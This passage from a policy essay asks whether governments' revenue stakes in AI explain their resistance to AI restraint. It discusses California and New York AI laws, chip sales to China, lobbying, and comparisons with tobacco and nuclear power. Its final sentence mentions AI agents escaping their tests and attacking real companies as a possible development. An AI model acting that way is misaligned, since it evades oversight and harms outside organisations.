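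A government could want one national rule without opposing restraint, since a strict federal safety law would also spare companies from following 50 different state laws. But Congress has not passed such a law, so weakening state laws would leave companies with fewer rules.

Congress fits the fourth premise poorly. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. House Republican leaders considered reviving the ban later that year to prevent what Steve Scalise, the majority leader, called "regulatory chaos", according to Fox News. They could not get it into the annual defense bill. Senators had as much reason as Trump to worry about growth, but many cared more about protecting children online or about states' right to make their own laws.

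### California's vetoes and laws

In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the legislature had passed by a wide margin. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. The state could have sued companies that broke these rules.

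Newsom noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but he did not mention the state's revenue. His main objection was that the bill could give the public a false sense of security, because it covered only the most expensive models and smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation but cannot stop them from releasing a model. Anthropic endorsed the bill. A group of experts Newsom appointed after the 2024 veto had recommended more transparency.

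California's stake in AI grew between the two decisions as share prices rose. If a larger stake always led to weaker rules, Newsom should have been less willing to sign a safety law in 2025, but he signed one. That law would cost companies very little, however, so a governor worried about revenue might also have signed it. If AI provides 6% of General Fund revenue, a law that lowered AI share prices enough to cut that revenue by a tenth would cost the state about $1.5 billion a year, more than it spent in 2026 to delay cuts to payments for clinics and dentists.

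In October 2025 Newsom signed a bill requiring operators of companion chatbots to have procedures for users who talk about suicide. He vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many of these chatbots away from children, on the grounds that it might amount to a complete ban for them. Chatbots for children probably bring California hardly any tax, so concern for revenue is a poor explanation of the veto. Technology companies' lobbying against the bill is a better one, though Newsom may also have sincerely believed that the bill was too broad.

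### New York

New York doesn't fit the argument well, because it has been willing to restrain AI even though it collects a lot of tax from Wall Street, whose profits have grown partly because of AI spending. In December 2025, the same month that Trump threatened to withhold money from states with burdensome AI laws, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. New York has since paused permits for large data-center projects. Stan cites this pause against Trump's claim that opposition to data centers had failed.

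The permit pause directly deprives New York of construction jobs and local property tax. But most of the state's AI-related revenue comes from bonuses and trading profits, which don't depend on where companies build their data centers. The RAISE Act, like California's law, is also cheap for developers to follow. New York has therefore shown that it will restrain AI when much of its own revenue is safe. A law that threatened to bring down AI shares would be a harder test.

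Local opposition can also outweigh the financial stake in states that want to attract technology companies. Texas has many data centers, and its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, generally supports Trump, but he said that the data-center companies had "dug their own grave".

### China, lobbying and belief in AI's benefits

Trump usually gives competition with China as his main reason for opposing restraint. Officials might also oppose it because companies have lobbied them, or because they believe AI will do far more good than harm. The table gives a rough prediction of how a government would respond to three proposals if it acted on only one of these motives.

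| Proposal | Protecting its own stake | Competing with China | Responding to lobbying | Believing AI is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A limit that binds the US and China equally | Oppose | Accept | Depends on which companies lobby | Oppose |
| An end to sales of advanced chips to China | Oppose | Support | Oppose if chipmakers have the most influence | No strong view |
| A cheap testing rule that leading developers support | Accept | Accept | Accept unless other companies object | See no need for it |

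The chip proposal provides the most evidence so far. Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to Chinese companies in return for 25% of the revenue. That fits lobbying by Nvidia and an interest in the money better than it fits rivalry with China, because an administration mainly concerned with staying ahead would be expected to keep its best chips from China. But his administration tightened the chip rules in November 2026, and some officials think selling chips keeps Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Trump's reply to Amodei also doesn't fully fit the China explanation, because Amodei's plan included strict limits on chip exports, which would slow China down.

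Nobody has yet presented Trump and Xi Jinping with a detailed limit on AI that would bind both countries. Trump wrote that Xi had just promised not to obstruct AI, but Stan notes that Trump did not say where Xi made this promise. That same week, China's minister of state security warned that AI endangered national security, though he was mostly worried about how foreign powers would use it. If China offered a limit that both countries could verify and the United States still refused, competition with China would no longer be a good explanation for the refusal.

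Lobbying better explains the May reversal. Fortune (2026) credited technology billionaires with persuading Trump to abandon the order, and reported that many of his own supporters favored regulating AI. Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026) reported that in July Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, warned Washington not to let "science fiction" fears drive policy. But in September the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for a slowdown, and Trump turned them down. The same day, he phoned Huang during a recording, and they agreed that people were too alarmed about AI. If lobbying also explains Trump's refusal, chipmakers and investors must have had more influence than the developers.

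The third motive, belief in AI's benefits, is the hardest to separate from a government's stake. In January 2026 Sacks warned that Americans could lose the AI race through too much pessimism (Bove, 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*). If Trump really thinks the danger is a hoax, he needs no financial reason to reject a slowdown. But people find it easier to believe that something is harmless when they profit from it, so the stake may have helped produce the belief. The June ban suggests that his administration will act when it accepts that a particular danger is real.

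Better evidence could come from comparing officials who have similar beliefs but different amounts at stake. Researchers could compare state legislators' votes on similar AI bills in states that rely heavily on capital gains tax and in states that do not tax income, such as Texas. They would need to adjust for campaign donations from AI companies, because the states with the most revenue at stake probably also have the most lobbyists. Internal budget estimates would also help. If officials supported a safety bill until a finance department calculated its cost, then dropped it soon afterwards, the estimate probably influenced their decision.

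A stock-market crash would be an imperfect test of whether the stake holds governments back, because it could change more than the stake. It would reduce the stake, which might make governments more willing to restrain AI. But it could also leave companies with less to spend on lobbying and convince officials that AI was less powerful, and therefore less dangerous, than they had thought.

### How AI differs from tobacco and oil

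An AI disaster could destroy the revenue that a government was trying to protect. By contrast, smoking kills people without threatening next year's cigarette tax, and an oil exporter can keep selling oil while the climate warms. Nuclear power is a better precedent for AI. Japan shut down all its reactors within about 14 months of the 2011 Fukushima accident.

This gives a government a financial reason to restrain AI, if its officials plan far enough ahead. Suppose a government collects $10 billion a year from AI, and each year there is a 3% chance of a disaster that ends this income for good. A restraint would cut the income by 5% and lower the yearly chance of disaster to 1%. Over 20 years, the government can expect to collect about $171 billion with the restraint and $148 billion without it. Over three years, the totals are $27.9 billion with it and $28.2 billion without it. The restraint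 takes about four years to pay for itself, which is the length of a presidential term.

AI's promised gains are also broader than those from tobacco or oil, and most of them lie in the future. Cigarettes support few jobs outside their own industry, whereas AI might improve medicine, software and many other products. Restraining AI could therefore worry voters and companies with no direct connection to AI developers, which could make governments more dependent on AI than on tobacco. But most of this income is not yet in any budget, so a government that gives it up does not have to fire teachers or cut pensions, whereas Saudi Arabia might if it lost its oil income. Share prices are the exception, because they let investors profit and governments collect tax today on earnings that may never arrive.

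Cigarette companies fought restrictions for decades, but several leaders of AI companies have asked for restrictions on AI. This should make restraint politically easier, since officials could say they were doing what the industry wanted. Trump instead asked why business leaders would want regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". If he was protecting growth, the government had become more committed to fast AI development than some of the companies doing it, and lobbying by those companies cannot explain why.

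The companies may also have selfish reasons for wanting a pause, though that would not make them wrong about the danger. EconoTimes points out that a pause could delay stricter laws such as Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence, stop smaller rivals from catching up, and give companies time to earn back what they have spent on existing models. Sacks accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", and added that companies afraid of their own models could slow down without anyone's permission. But a company that slowed down alone would lose customers to its rivals, which is why Amodei wanted them to slow down together.

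The danger from AI is much less settled than the danger from smoking. By the time the states sued cigarette makers in the 1990s, doctors had been counting smokers' deaths for decades, but an AI catastrophe has not happened, so there are no deaths from one to count. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone in the next ten years at more than 10%, as 凤凰网 reported, while Trump dismisses the idea entirely. An official with a stake in AI can oppose restraint by choosing a low estimate, without denying well-established facts. But an official with no stake can also have an honest reason to wait for more evidence, so waiting is weaker evidence of dependence for AI than it was for tobacco. A low estimate will be harder to defend if more AI agents escape their tests and attack real companies.
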